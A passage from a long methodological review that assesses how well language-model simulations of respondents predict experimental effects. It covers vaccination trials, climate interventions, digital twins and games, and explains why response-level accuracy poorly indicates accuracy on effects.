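In the first experiment, participants choose between responses to an epidemic, which are described by either the lives they would save or the lives that would be lost. People tend to take more risks when the outcomes are described as losses. In the second, participants read about a damaging military event in which people either did or did not die, then judge whether the other country acted with hostile intent. In the third, participants evaluate the same proposal attributed to different authors, to test whether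 people value it less when they think it comes from an adversary.

The human data cover 760 people who decided alone, 406 groups of equals, and 365 groups in which a leader made the final decision after hearing from advisers. Zhu and colleagues simulated all of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave each simulated participant a real respondent's survey answers and a short narrative about that person. In the groups, all participants saw the same chat history at the start of each round, and each then wrote a message or passed. After the discussion, each participant privately recorded a decision. The group's decision was the median in groups of equals and the leader's choice in groups with advisers.

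Zhu and colleagues then classified each effect, for people and for the model, as significantly positive, significantly negative or not significant, and compared the two classifications.

| Experiment | Alone | Group of equals | Leader with advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved or lost | same | same | same |
| Hostile intent | same | significant only among people | same |
| Author of the proposal | same (not significant) | same | opposite signs, significant only in the model |

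For people deciding alone, all three classifications agree. In groups, four of six agree, and the direction of the effect is right in five of six. That is a good record, but the sample is small, and random guessing would get at least five of six directions right about 11% of the time. Kertzer and colleagues had found that neither kind of discussion significantly weakened the biases, so a forecaster could have done well by assuming that groups behave like individuals, without simulating any conversations. The experiments were also public before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the first is a version of a famous problem in psychology.

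When GPT-4o received only the text of the task, without the survey answers, it still matched people on the first two experiments, but on the third it produced a significant effect that people did not show. Adding the survey answers removed that effect. It also brought the spread of responses much closer to the human spread in the first two experiments, but hardly changed it in the third.

The simulation may have missed the effect on hostile intent in groups of equals because of the phrase "without further information" in the task. In the transcripts, the simulated participants kept returning to this phrase and agreed that they should find out more before judging. The deaths then influenced their judgments less than they influenced people's. Members of simulated groups also ended up closer to each other than members of human groups did in this experiment and the one about proposals, but not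 in the one about the epidemic. Where a leader decided, the average variance of final choices within a group was 0.178 in the simulation and 0.142 among people.

### Who responds more strongly?

An average effect can hide large differences between people. If a message wins over Democrats and puts off Republicans, a campaign needs to know that even when the average effect is zero. Simulation seems well suited to finding these differences because every simulated respondent has a profile.

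According to Bickley, GPT-4's predictions in the 70-experiment archive were broadly accurate across demographic groups, though somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This suggests that the predictions don't fail completely for some groups, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can predict how groups differ.

| Treatment | Effect among men | Effect among women | Prediction for both |
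|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| E | 10 | 9 | 20 |

The prediction is the same for men and women. It still correlates at 1.00 with the effects among men and at 0.95 with those among women, because the treatments that work well for men here also work well for women. When effects hardly differ between groups, good predictions of the overall effects are also good predictions for each group. An evaluator therefore has to test the interaction, which is the difference between the effects in two groups, to find out whether a model can predict who responds more strongly. In the table, the differences between women and men are 1, 0, −1, 1 and −1, while the predicted difference is always zero.

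Zhu and colleagues ran such a test on the people who decided alone. They checked 108 interactions between a treatment and a personal characteristic, again sorting each into positive, negative or not significant. GPT-4o's classification matched the human one in 91 cases (84%), but all 91 were interactions that were not significant in either group. Of the other 17, six were significant only among people and 11 only in the simulation.

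The 84% is about what chance would give. If the model's 11 significant interactions had fallen at random among the 108, it would have agreed with people on about 92 null results, or 85%. Always answering "no difference" would have been right in 102 cases, or 94%.

GPT-4o may not have missed any real differences, because the human data may have contained none large enough to detect. The human data gave six significant results in 108 tests at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce five or six if there were no differences. The result therefore doesn't support using simulations to find out whom a message will persuade, but it also can't show that a better model would fail where such differences are large.

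For predictions of how personal characteristics relate to the answers themselves, whatever the treatment, the classifications agreed in 70.6% of cases. Zhu and colleagues warn against using this figure and the 84% to rank the two tasks, because the figures are based on different mixtures of significant and null results.

### Larger and newer models

Among models from roughly the period of GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024), larger ones did clearly better. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments from operations management, which studies matters such as stock-keeping and queues. A model passed an experiment if its simulated data supported the original hypotheses at the 1% significance level. In Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 family, the version with 7 billion weights passed three of the nine experiments and the version with 72 billion passed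 seven. Nearly every model failed at least one, most often a study of how waiting time affects what consumers buy. As in the scenario experiments, a weakness of this standard is that models get credit for finding effects but no penalty for finding too many.

Evidence on 2026 models comes from a different task. Vivalt used direct prediction, and the economic interventions in her study go well beyond messages in a questionnaire. Her study is still useful for comparing models because six of them answered the same 862 questions, drawn from 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards. The last column of the table gives each model's proportional reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero.

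| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0% |
| Average of the other papers | 0.0348 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 47% |

All six models beat both baselines before any rescaling, which they could not have done if they had doubled every effect. The overestimate may have disappeared because the models were newer or because Vivalt changed the method. Her models stated an effect directly and worked from detailed study plans. Separating the two explanations would require simulating the 70-experiment archive with a 2026 model.

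GPT-5.1 predicted much less accurately than the other five models in the table. The differences among those five are small enough to be partly luck. When Vivalt sent Fable 5 identical requests a second time, on a somewhat larger set of 1,386 questions, its mean squared error fell from 0.0323 to 0.0296, a larger change than the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The individual forecasts were still fairly stable. They correlated between the two runs at 0.90 for GPT-5.1 and at 0.96 or higher for every other model. Two alternative prompts, one of which asked the model to consider the relevant literature first, changed the results little.

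## Why does accuracy fall for similar treatments and for behaviour in the field?

GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results in Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive of 15 megastudies than in the 70 survey experiments. The averaged forecasts of many experts had similar correlations for the megastudies, so people find them hard to predict too.

The 2024 version of the study by Hewitt and colleagues includes nine megastudies with 346 effects and reports survey and field experiments separately. The correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.47 for the survey megastudies and 0.27 for the field megastudies, compared with 0.85 in the main archive. For effects that experts had also forecast, the correlation was 0.37 for GPT-4 and 0.25 for the experts. GPT-4's lead may have depended on which nine megastudies were available, since it and the experts were similarly accurate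 in the larger archive.

Even a correlation of 0.27 between predicted and observed effects can help somewhat in choosing a treatment. Suppose a health authority has 20 text messages reminding people to get a flu vaccine and sends everyone the one with the highest predicted effect. If predicted and observed effects are roughly normally distributed and their correlation is r, the expected gain over picking a message at random is 1.87 × r standard deviations of the observed effects. If that standard deviation is 1 percentage point, the expected gain is 0.5 points at r = 0.27 and 0.9 points at r = 0.47. For an authority that contacts a million people, a gain of 0.5 points means 5,000 more vaccinations.

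### What could lower the correlation

In the survey archive, a model can raise its score by recognising which message is meant to persuade. This doesn't help it rank the 20 reminders, because all of them are meant to increase vaccination. Knowing which kinds of study have large effects doesn't help either, because the predictions are scored within a single megastudy.

Similar treatments also tend to have similar effects, which lowers the correlation even if the forecaster's errors are no larger. Suppose the authority sends each reminder to 5,000 people and about 30% of them get vaccinated. Chance shifts each group's vaccination rate by about 0.65 percentage points. Suppose also that the model's own errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and are unrelated to the true effects.

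| Standard deviation of the true effects | r for a perfect forecaster | r for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 2 points | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 1 point | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The model's predictions are equally far from the true effects in every row. Their correlation with the observed effects still more than halves, mainly because the true effects vary less. Random error in the observed effects accounts for a smaller part of the drop, and the adjusted correlation would correct only for that part.

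Field experiments add two further difficulties. Researchers can give a model a text message word for word, but the effect of a programme in which pharmacists offer customers a voucher also depends on how the pharmacists explain it and how long the queue is, which a description may leave out. Field experiments also measure what people do rather than what they intend to do. Someone may intend to get vaccinated and then never find the time, so a model that predicts intentions well could still be wrong about vaccinations.

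The three correlations from 2024 can rule out some of these explanations.

| | Survey archive | Survey megastudies | Field megastudies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All treatments push the same way | seldom | yes | yes |
| Differences between true effects | probably larger | probably small | probably small |
| Text describes the treatment well | mostly | mostly | often not |
| Outcome | answers | answers | behaviour |
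| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

Most of the fall, from 0.85 to 0.47, occurs between two sets of questionnaires, so the gap between intention and action can't explain it. Poor descriptions probably explain little of it. The remaining possible explanations are that the treatments push the same way, the true differences are smaller, and accuracy is scored within a study. All three are present in every megastudy, so the overall correlations can't separate them. Researchers could learn more by returning to the 70 survey experiments and scoring only comparisons between two messages with the same aim. If the correlation dropped to about 0.5 there as well, the fall would not need an explanation specific to megastudies.

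The further fall from 0.47 to 0.27 must have other causes, because the treatments push in the same direction in both kinds of megastudy. In the field experiments, behaviour may be harder to predict, the descriptions may be poorer, the true differences may be smaller, and the results may contain more chance error. The gap may also be partly due to chance. If the 346 effects were independent and split evenly between surveys and field experiments, the gap would be about two standard errors. The real uncertainty is larger, because effects from the same megastudy share a control group and there were only nine megastudies.

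To isolate the gap between intention and action, a team would need to measure both for the same treatments. For each reminder, it could ask a random half of the recipients whether they plan to get vaccinated and check the medical records of the other half. The team would use separate halves because asking people about their plans can change what they do.

The experts' similar accuracy counts against the idea that GPT-4 lacks some insight into behaviour that specialists have. It doesn't establish why accuracy falls, because small differences, noisy results and descriptions that omit important details would lower the experts' accuracy too.

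### Field experiments as multiple-choice questions

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* reports a much more favourable result, with GPT-4o picking the right conclusion 78% of the time. Chen, Hu and Lu started with 6,544 papers from leading economics journals, published between 2000 and 2024, that contained keywords related to field experiments. Claude 3 Opus screened the titles and abstracts, and then the full texts, for papers that reported a field experiment. After a manual check, 276 papers remained, on topics such as discrimination in hiring, incentives in schools and household finance.

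Claude extracted the aim, treatments, duration, outcomes, participants and procedure of each experiment, and listed the conclusions separately. It then wrote two false versions of every conclusion, one with the direction reversed and one stating that there was no relationship. For example, one true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce quarterly employment rates, and the false versions were that vouchers increase these rates and that the two are unrelated. An OpenAI model read the description and chose among the three versions, which appeared in random order. The researchers repeated each question 20 times.

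They also checked the extracted conclusions against the papers and discarded 377, nearly a quarter, because they were incomprehensible or did not appear in the papers. This left 1,261. They removed the numbers from 86 of these, so that "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". The test therefore covers whether there was an effect and its direction, but not its size.

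| Model | Answer at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

In the last column, the model first named the factors that should determine the answer and then chose an option. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 10 points but GPT-4o's by only 3.

The model was right 78% of the time on average, but it was right nearly every time for 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time for 18%. If each answer had an independent 78% chance of being right, the model would hardly ever get more than half of its 20 attempts at a question wrong. Its errors are therefore mostly consistent mistakes about particular experiments, and asking again won't correct them. A majority vote over the 20 answers could be right about at most 82% of the conclusions. Consistency is also a poor guarantee of accuracy, since the model was wrong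 on about one in five of the conclusions for which it gave nearly the same answer every time.

Chen, Hu and Lu attribute the failures to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The evidence for this is weak. Claude labelled how far each conclusion concerned each of seven topics and whether its tone was positive or negative, and the researchers then ran six regressions to test whether these labels predicted accuracy. No topic was a significant predictor by itself in any of them, though in four a positive tone on ethnicity was associated with higher accuracy. For GPT-4o with reasoning, the best performer, all 14 variables together explained only 1.7% of the variation in accuracy, which is no more than chance could produce (p = 0.32). Claude's content filter also stopped it from labelling 306 conclusions, which may well have included the most sensitive ones.

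The models consistently get some field experiments wrong, and we don't know how to recognise those experiments in advance. This is a serious limitation for someone planning a trial, because they can't tell whether a given forecast is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. The forecasts would be useful if each had a 78% chance of being right.

### What an accuracy of 78% means

An accuracy of 78% is less impressive than it looks next to the 33% expected from guessing, because the conclusions come from published papers. Journals tend to publish experiments that found something, and anyone who knows this can usually rule out "no relationship", which raises the guessing rate to almost 50%. They can also often get the direction right by choosing the expected one.

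Suppose that 85% of the conclusions report an effect and that 90% of those effects go in the direction an informed reader would expect. Someone who always chose the expected direction would be right about 77% of the time, without being able to tell a successful programme from a failed one. Both percentages are invented, and the true ones could be lower, but 78% accuracy is impressive only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of this rule. The comparison between models has the same problem, since a newer model could improve simply by choosing the expected direction more consistently.

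Models can also score well on a test with few null results even if they often predict effects that people did not show. In the 2024 version of Cui, Li and Zhou's replication study, *Can AI replace human subjects?*, GPT-4 predicted an effect in 71.6% of the cases where the original researchers had found none. If a model recognised 28.4% of null results, as GPT-4 did, it would have to predict 87% of the real effects correctly to score 78% on the invented mixture above. The same model would score only 58% if half of the treatments had no effect.

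This helps to reconcile the 78% with the correlation of 0.27 in field megastudies. A general idea of what job training does can be enough to choose between "job training increases income" and its opposite. Ranking 20 training courses by how much they increase income requires information about why one course works better than another, which a model can lack even if it has the general idea.

### Economics trials and newer models

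Vivalt relied less on published conclusions by having Claude Opus 5 write the questions from study registrations, without access to the papers. The model wrote 14,103 questions for 39 papers, most of which reported randomised trials. Only 5,307 questions could be matched with a reported result, so what researchers choose to report still affects the test, though much less than when the questions come from a paper's conclusions.

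Besides the baselines of zero and the average effect in other papers, Vivalt considered the guess a policymaker might make from earlier studies. She used an older collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes and predicted each paper's result from the other papers on the same programme and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. These predictions had a median absolute error of 0.093 SD and a mean squared error of 0.095, compared with 0.053 SD and 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra on the new trials.

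Vivalt warns that the two sets of trials are not directly comparable, so this result does not show that Astra is better than a meta-analysis. On the new trials, always forecasting zero gives a mean squared error of 0.040, less than half that of the meta-analyses on the old trials. The older programmes were evidently harder to predict. A fair comparison would test Astra and the meta-analysis on the same trials.

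Vivalt's results also don't contradict the low correlations in megastudies. Her error figures combine papers on very different interventions, so they don't show whether newer models are also better at ranking similar treatments. To find out, a researcher would have to score the forecasts within each paper or test a 2026 model on the 15 megastudies.

Her data offer some support for the idea that poor descriptions cause errors, because forecasts were more accurate for studies with longer protocols. This is only an association, and teams that write long protocols may also run larger trials, whose results contain less chance error, or study interventions that are easier to predict. A better test would compare a model's forecasts from the full and shortened protocols of the same trial.

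### Two vaccination trials

A team planning a trial needs a forecast for one intervention in one population, and average accuracy over many trials is a poor guide to the accuracy of that forecast. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines two completed trials in detail. Both promoted COVID-19 vaccination and used administrative records to check who had been vaccinated.

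In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, while four other treatments changed it by between −2.1 and 0.8 points. In rural Ghana, where whole villages received the same treatment, a low cash incentive raised vaccination by 13.3 points, a high one raised it by 11.2 points, and a health message lowered it by 3.2 points. Only the Swedish payment and the low cash incentive had statistically significant effects. These figures come from the 60% of each trial that the researchers reserved for testing.

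The researchers simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four open-weight models from the OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights each. All five are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The researchers gave each model a description of the setting, one participant and that person's treatment, and the model output a probability that the person would get vaccinated. They used the open-weight models as released and after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task.

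Without data from the trial, the predictions were erratic. After fine-tuning on other vaccination experiments and surveys, the four open-weight models predicted that the Swedish payment would change the vaccination rate by 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points. Before this fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B came close to the Swedish effects only because it predicted a vaccination rate of about 2% under every treatment, and so no effects. GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points for the payment, the same as the published estimate, which may have been in its training data.

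Bickley points out that simulated respondents lack local knowledge and expects this to matter most for populations that are poorly represented online. That is plausible, but predictions were also poor for Sweden, which is well documented online. The largest error by a released open-weight model in predicting a vaccination rate was 75 percentage points in Sweden and 57 in Ghana.

The researchers then fine-tuned the open-weight models on a pilot sample, a randomly chosen fifth of each trial. The table compares the fine-tuned models' RMSE, in percentage points, with that of forecasts made without a language model.

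| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of any treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| The effects measured in the pilot | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Models fine-tuned on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Error that chance alone can produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

Every forecast in the table is within the range that chance alone can produce. In Ghana, even a forecaster who knew the true effects could be off by as much as 14.3 points. It's therefore unclear from these data whether the fine-tuned models had learned anything about the treatments. By contrast, the models fine-tuned only on other studies had errors of 8.0 to 19.1 points in Sweden, which chance can't explain.

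Ghana's results are so noisy because people in the same village tended to make the same choice. The correlation between the choices of two people from the same village was 0.65, and the test sample had 1,350 people in 137 villages, or about 10 per village. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per village and ρ is that correlation. Here the divisor is about 6.8, so the 1,350 people provide roughly as much information as 200 independent people would, spread over four groups.

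A description can also leave out information that would help predict behaviour. Much of the variation in vaccination was between villages, and Batistoni and colleagues found that participants' demographic profiles did not identify which villages had high rates. A larger model given the same profiles would still lack that information. But it might predict the effect of a cash incentive correctly, because village differences that are the same with and without the incentive cancel out when the two are compared.

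## Does imitating respondents well mean predicting effects well?

Before an experiment has been run, researchers have no observed effect to check a model's prediction against, but they often have survey answers from similar people. Hullman and colleagues describe a common approach called validate-then-simulate, in which a team shows that simulated answers resemble human answers in one setting and then relies on simulations in a related one. This works for experiments only if models that imitate people's answers well also predict effects well.

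### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In the tax experiment, average support was 46 without the promise of school meals and 51 with it. If e_C and e_T are the errors in the model's averages for the control and treatment groups (predicted minus observed), then

error in the predicted effect = e_T − e_C.

The table compares four models that each give everyone in a group the same rating. The response error is the average distance between a person's real rating and the model's rating for their group. It is calculated by assuming that real ratings are roughly normally distributed with an SD of 25 points.

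| Predicted ratings (control, treatment) | Response error | Predicted effect | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 and 51 | 19.9 | 5 | 0 |
| 48.5 and 48.5 | 20.0 | 0 | 5 |
| 49 and 48 | 20.1 | −1 | 6 |
| 60 and 65 | 23.0 | 5 | 0 |

The model with the largest response error predicts the effect exactly. Individuals differ so much that even predicting the true averages gives a response error of 19.9 points, and missing the whole effect adds only 0.1 points. Response error would therefore barely show whether a model had predicted the effect.

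The same problem arises with yes-or-no outcomes. Batistoni and colleagues scored predictions of who would get vaccinated with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). An effect of 5 percentage points changes this score by only about 0.002. After fine-tuning on a pilot sample, their models reduced the squared error for individual Swedes by 15–17% compared with predicting the group's vaccination rate for everyone. But the models predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points for the cash payment, and the observed effect was 4.7.

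Over many experiments, what matters is how closely the errors in the two groups agree. If both have a typical size of s and their correlation is c, the typical effect error is

s · √(2(1 − c)).

If a model's group averages are typically off by 10 points and its errors in the two groups are unrelated, its estimate of the effect is typically off by about 14 points. For that error to fall to 2.5 points, half the real effect of the school-meals message, the errors in the two groups would have to correlate at 0.97.

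Interactions are even harder to predict because they depend on four averages. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that in the replications by Cui, Li and Zhou, GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of main effects but only 46–63% of interactions. Chance error in the human results may explain part of this gap, since interactions are also harder to estimate in people.

### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

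Li and Ji measured response errors and effect errors in the same simulations. Their human data came from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate interventions or none. One intervention told people that 99% of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change, and another asked them to write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by the number of trees (up to eight) that participants got planted by working on an online task. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

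Li and Ji simulated every participant with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The prompt gave the person's age, gender, country, education, household possessions, social status, political views and estimate of the scientific consensus, followed by the text of the intervention if the person had received one. For comparison, they fitted two kinds of regression to the human data.

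| Outcome | Response error: regressions | Response error: language models | Effect error: regressions | Effect error: language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 15.3–15.4 | 16.0–18.0 | 3.0 | 6.5–12.5 |
| Policy support | 13.9–14.1 | 15.2–17.2 | 2.9 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Action | 39.7–41.5 | 40.7–43.2 | 7.0–7.2 | 8.4–16.4 |
| Average | 23.0–23.7 | 24.3–26.1 | 4.3–4.4 | 8.7–9.4 |

On average, the language models' response errors were only 7% larger than the regressions', but their effect errors were 2.1 times as large. The effect errors varied a lot by model and outcome. Claude had the largest effect error for belief and the smallest for action, where its error was close to the regressions'. Gemini's error was close to the regressions' for policy support but was the largest for action.

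The paper gives two different accounts of how Li and Ji fitted the regressions, and the meaning of the comparison depends on which is right. The methods section describes a separate regression for each condition. These regressions would have been fitted to data from people who received the intervention, which nobody forecasting a new experiment has. The supplement describes regressions fitted to all 12 conditions together, using only personal characteristics. Such a regression has no information about the intervention, so it predicts almost no effect for any condition. If the supplement is right, the language models were about twice as far off as a forecaster who always predicts no effect.

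Chance also contributes to the measured errors. Each country had about 80 people per condition, so if answers within a country have an SD of 20 points, chance alone would make the observed effects differ from the true effects by 2.5 points on average. That could account for most of the regressions' 3-point error on belief and policy support. The language models' errors include the same chance component, so their predictions are probably more than twice as far from the true effects as the regressions' predictions are.

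How well a model imitated a country's respondents was only weakly related to how well it predicted effects there. Across countries, the rank correlation between response error and effect error was 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, only three countries (Chile, China and Portugal) were among the ten best on both measures, and chance alone would give one or two. The correlation may be low partly because each country's observed effects contain chance error, which would hide a moderate relationship. Even so, it is far too low to justify choosing a country for simulation by its response error.

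### A better prompt for answers, a worse one for effects

Researchers often try several prompts and keep the one whose answers best match human data. Li and Ji imitated this by testing five alternatives to their basic prompt on the control group alone, where there is no effect to measure. They then ran the full simulation with two of the five. One added the real answers of six people similar to the simulated respondent, from the same country and condition. The other had the model work out the respondent's values, beliefs and sense of obligation about the environment before answering.

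The prompt with real examples gave the lowest response error in all three models, but it increased the effect error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For action, Gemini's effect error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points and Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2. This is surprising because the examples for treated participants came from people who had received the same intervention, so the prompt contained evidence of its effect. Increases this large mean that the examples shifted the simulated average for treated participants by a very different amount than the average for untreated participants.

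The prompt about values had mixed results for response error but reduced effect error in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Its average effect error was 5.4 to 5.8 points, depending on the model. This was the lowest of any prompt for every model, but still higher than the error of the regressions. Across the 18 combinations of prompt, model and outcome, larger improvements in response error tended to go with larger increases in effect error (a rank correlation of −0.52).

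Two further climate experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, complicate this result. In the first, adding real examples reduced the response error from 28.1 to 21.1 points and the effect error from 26.5 to 19.3, so better imitation went with better predictions. In the second, adding examples changed neither error by more than 0.02 points. We therefore can't conclude that realistic answers generally make predicted effects worse. The more consistent finding is that a researcher choosing prompts by response error would have rejected the one that predicted effects best, since the prompt about values had the highest response error and the lowest effect error in both experiments.

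### Removing or reversing the message

If a model predicts an effect from a message's content, the prediction should change when the content does. Li and Ji tested this with GPT-4o-mini on three interventions. They made three versions of each: a paraphrase, one without the persuasive content and one with the message reversed. The reversed message on scientific consensus, for example, attributed climate change mainly to natural cycles.

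Reversing the consensus message reduced the model's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points and on policy support by 3.7. Reversing a message that more and more people are taking action on climate change reduced the overestimates by 2.4 and 2.2 points. So the model's predictions for attitudes depended somewhat on the messages' content. But the milder edits sometimes reduced the overestimate by a similar amount, which is hard to explain if the model was responding only to the strength of the argument.

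For action, the changes in error followed no sensible pattern. Paraphrasing the consensus message changed the error by −0.4 points, removing its persuasive content changed it by +3.5, and reversing the message changed it by −1.3. Li and Ji call these figures signed errors in one place and absolute errors in another, so it is unclear whether the predicted effect rose or fell.

The simulated participants' actions also followed their attitudes too closely. Among people, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with real examples and 0.75 with the prompt about values, even though Li and Ji simulated each outcome separately. A model that treats action as a consequence of belief will predict that a message that changes beliefs will also get more trees planted.

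This can't be the whole explanation for the large effect errors. The prompt about values produced by far the strongest link between belief and action, yet also the lowest effect errors. Weakening the link didn't reliably reduce the errors. When Li and Ji instructed the model to infer attitudes and behaviour separately, its effect error for action rose by 2.3 to 3.4 points. When they told it that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes, the error fell by 2.1 points for the consensus message, hardly changed for the message about other people's actions, and rose by 8.1 points for an exercise in which people imagined their future selves.

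All three models were small and, by late 2026, well behind the best ones. All the interventions concerned climate change, where attitudes and behaviour may be less closely related than elsewhere. Exaggerating effects also raises effect error, so a model could do badly here and still rank treatments well, as GPT-4 did in the archive of 70 survey experiments. Newer models may well predict these effects better, but response error would still be a poor way to check, because people's answers vary much more than most messages can change them.

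### Simulating particular people

A digital twin is a model given a real person's earlier answers and asked to respond as that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Each twin received its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1.

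| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The personal answers made the twins slightly better at telling people apart but barely brought the twins' answers closer to each person's own. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall.

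The twins' correlation may be low partly because a person's earlier answers are of limited help in predicting their answers to new questions. A conventional machine-learning model trained on the same personal data and 650 participants' answers to the new questions reached a correlation of just under 0.29. It needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins, which were given none.

The results for effects were more worrying. In an earlier test, the same twins were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, yet they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects. In the new studies, the twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to keep a preselected option) in a classic version of the experiment, but not in a new version, where people did show it. They also missed two known effects of adding an extra option to a choice.

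HugAgent, a test based on interviews with 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing, showed a similar gap between inferring what people think and predicting how they will react. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (2026) reports in *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* that the best models inferred people's current beliefs with 77.6% accuracy but predicted their answers in new situations with only 68.6% accuracy. When people were asked again two weeks later, they gave the same answers 85.7% of the time. On healthcare, when GPT-4o predicted a change of view, it usually got the direction right (88.9%). But it was no better than a coin toss at predicting whether someone's view would change at all (49.4%), which is close to predicting whether a treatment has an effect.

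Errors about demographic groups matter less for predicted effects than these failures do. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that three leading models' estimates of particular groups' answers were less accurate than using the survey average for every group. But if a simulation makes women 10 points too supportive of the tax in both conditions, the error cancels when one condition is subtracted from the other. It affects the predicted effect only if it changes with the message.

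### Changing the rules of a game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models react to a change in the rules of a game as people do. In the game, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The request shows how many steps ahead a player has reasoned.

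People typically asked for 17. Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models in early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Most models asked for 19 or 20, and every model's distribution of requests differed significantly from the human one. Giving the models demographic profiles didn't help. Only GPT-4o fine-tuned on the original human data produced a distribution the researchers couldn't distinguish from people's.

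Two variants of the game serve as treatments. In one, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11, which leads more people to choose 19. In the other, asking for less than 20 always costs the same amount, and people's choices hardly change. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answers in both variants as in the original game. They were right about the second variant, but so would be a forecaster who always predicts no effect. GPT-3.5's answers changed in both variants, but in the first they moved towards 12, which few people choose. GPT-4 said it chose 19 to avoid losses, but its answers did not change when the rules fixed the size of the loss.

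Larger models may make the opposite mistake. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), larger models reason more steps ahead, and beyond a certain size they approach the equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone. People often stop well short of it, so a more capable model can be a less realistic player. It may still predict people well when a researcher asks it directly for the result, since a good forecaster can expect others to reason less deeply.

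### Too little variation

Simulated answers usually vary less than human ones. They can be too similar within a group even when the differences between groups are too large. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's for 154 of 164 outcomes. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal and tended to exaggerate differences between groups.

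Some of this compression follows from predicting individuals well, because the best guesses about individuals vary less than their real answers, just as the best forecasts of effects vary less than the effects themselves. If a model's guesses about support for the tax correlate with real ratings at 0.29, like the machine-learning model's in the twin studies, their SD should be only 0.29 × 25, or about 7 points. Adding random variation until the simulated ratings spread as widely as real ones would double the squared error.

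Compression can badly distort standardised effects, which are expressed in standard deviations. Among people, the school-meals message has a 5-point effect, or 0.2 SD. If a simulation produces the same 5-point effect but its ratings have an SD of 7, the standardised effect is 0.71 SD. That is about three and a half times the human figure, although the model predicted the difference in points perfectly. With the difference in points unchanged, halving the SD is enough to double any standardised effect.

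The distortion can also change the order of effects, and so which treatment looks best, because some outcomes are compressed more than others. Suppose the long message raises support for the tax by 5 points and trust in the government by 4, and both ratings have an SD of 25 among people. If the simulated SDs are 15 for support and 5 for trust, the standardised effects become 0.33 and 0.80, so the smaller effect looks more than twice as large as the other. Rescaling all the predictions by one factor can't restore the order.

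Dividing both the predicted and the observed effect by the human SD avoids the problem. Peng and colleagues did this when they compared the average answers of twins and people. For a new experiment, a researcher could take the SD from an earlier survey that used the same question, or keep the prediction in points.

Neither solution helps when compression changes the predicted difference itself. If 97% of simulated respondents already support the tax after reading the short message, the promise of school meals can raise support by at most 3 percentage points. In a real population where 60% support it after the same message, the promise could raise support by up to 40 points.

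## Can models predict results in neuroscience and the natural sciences?

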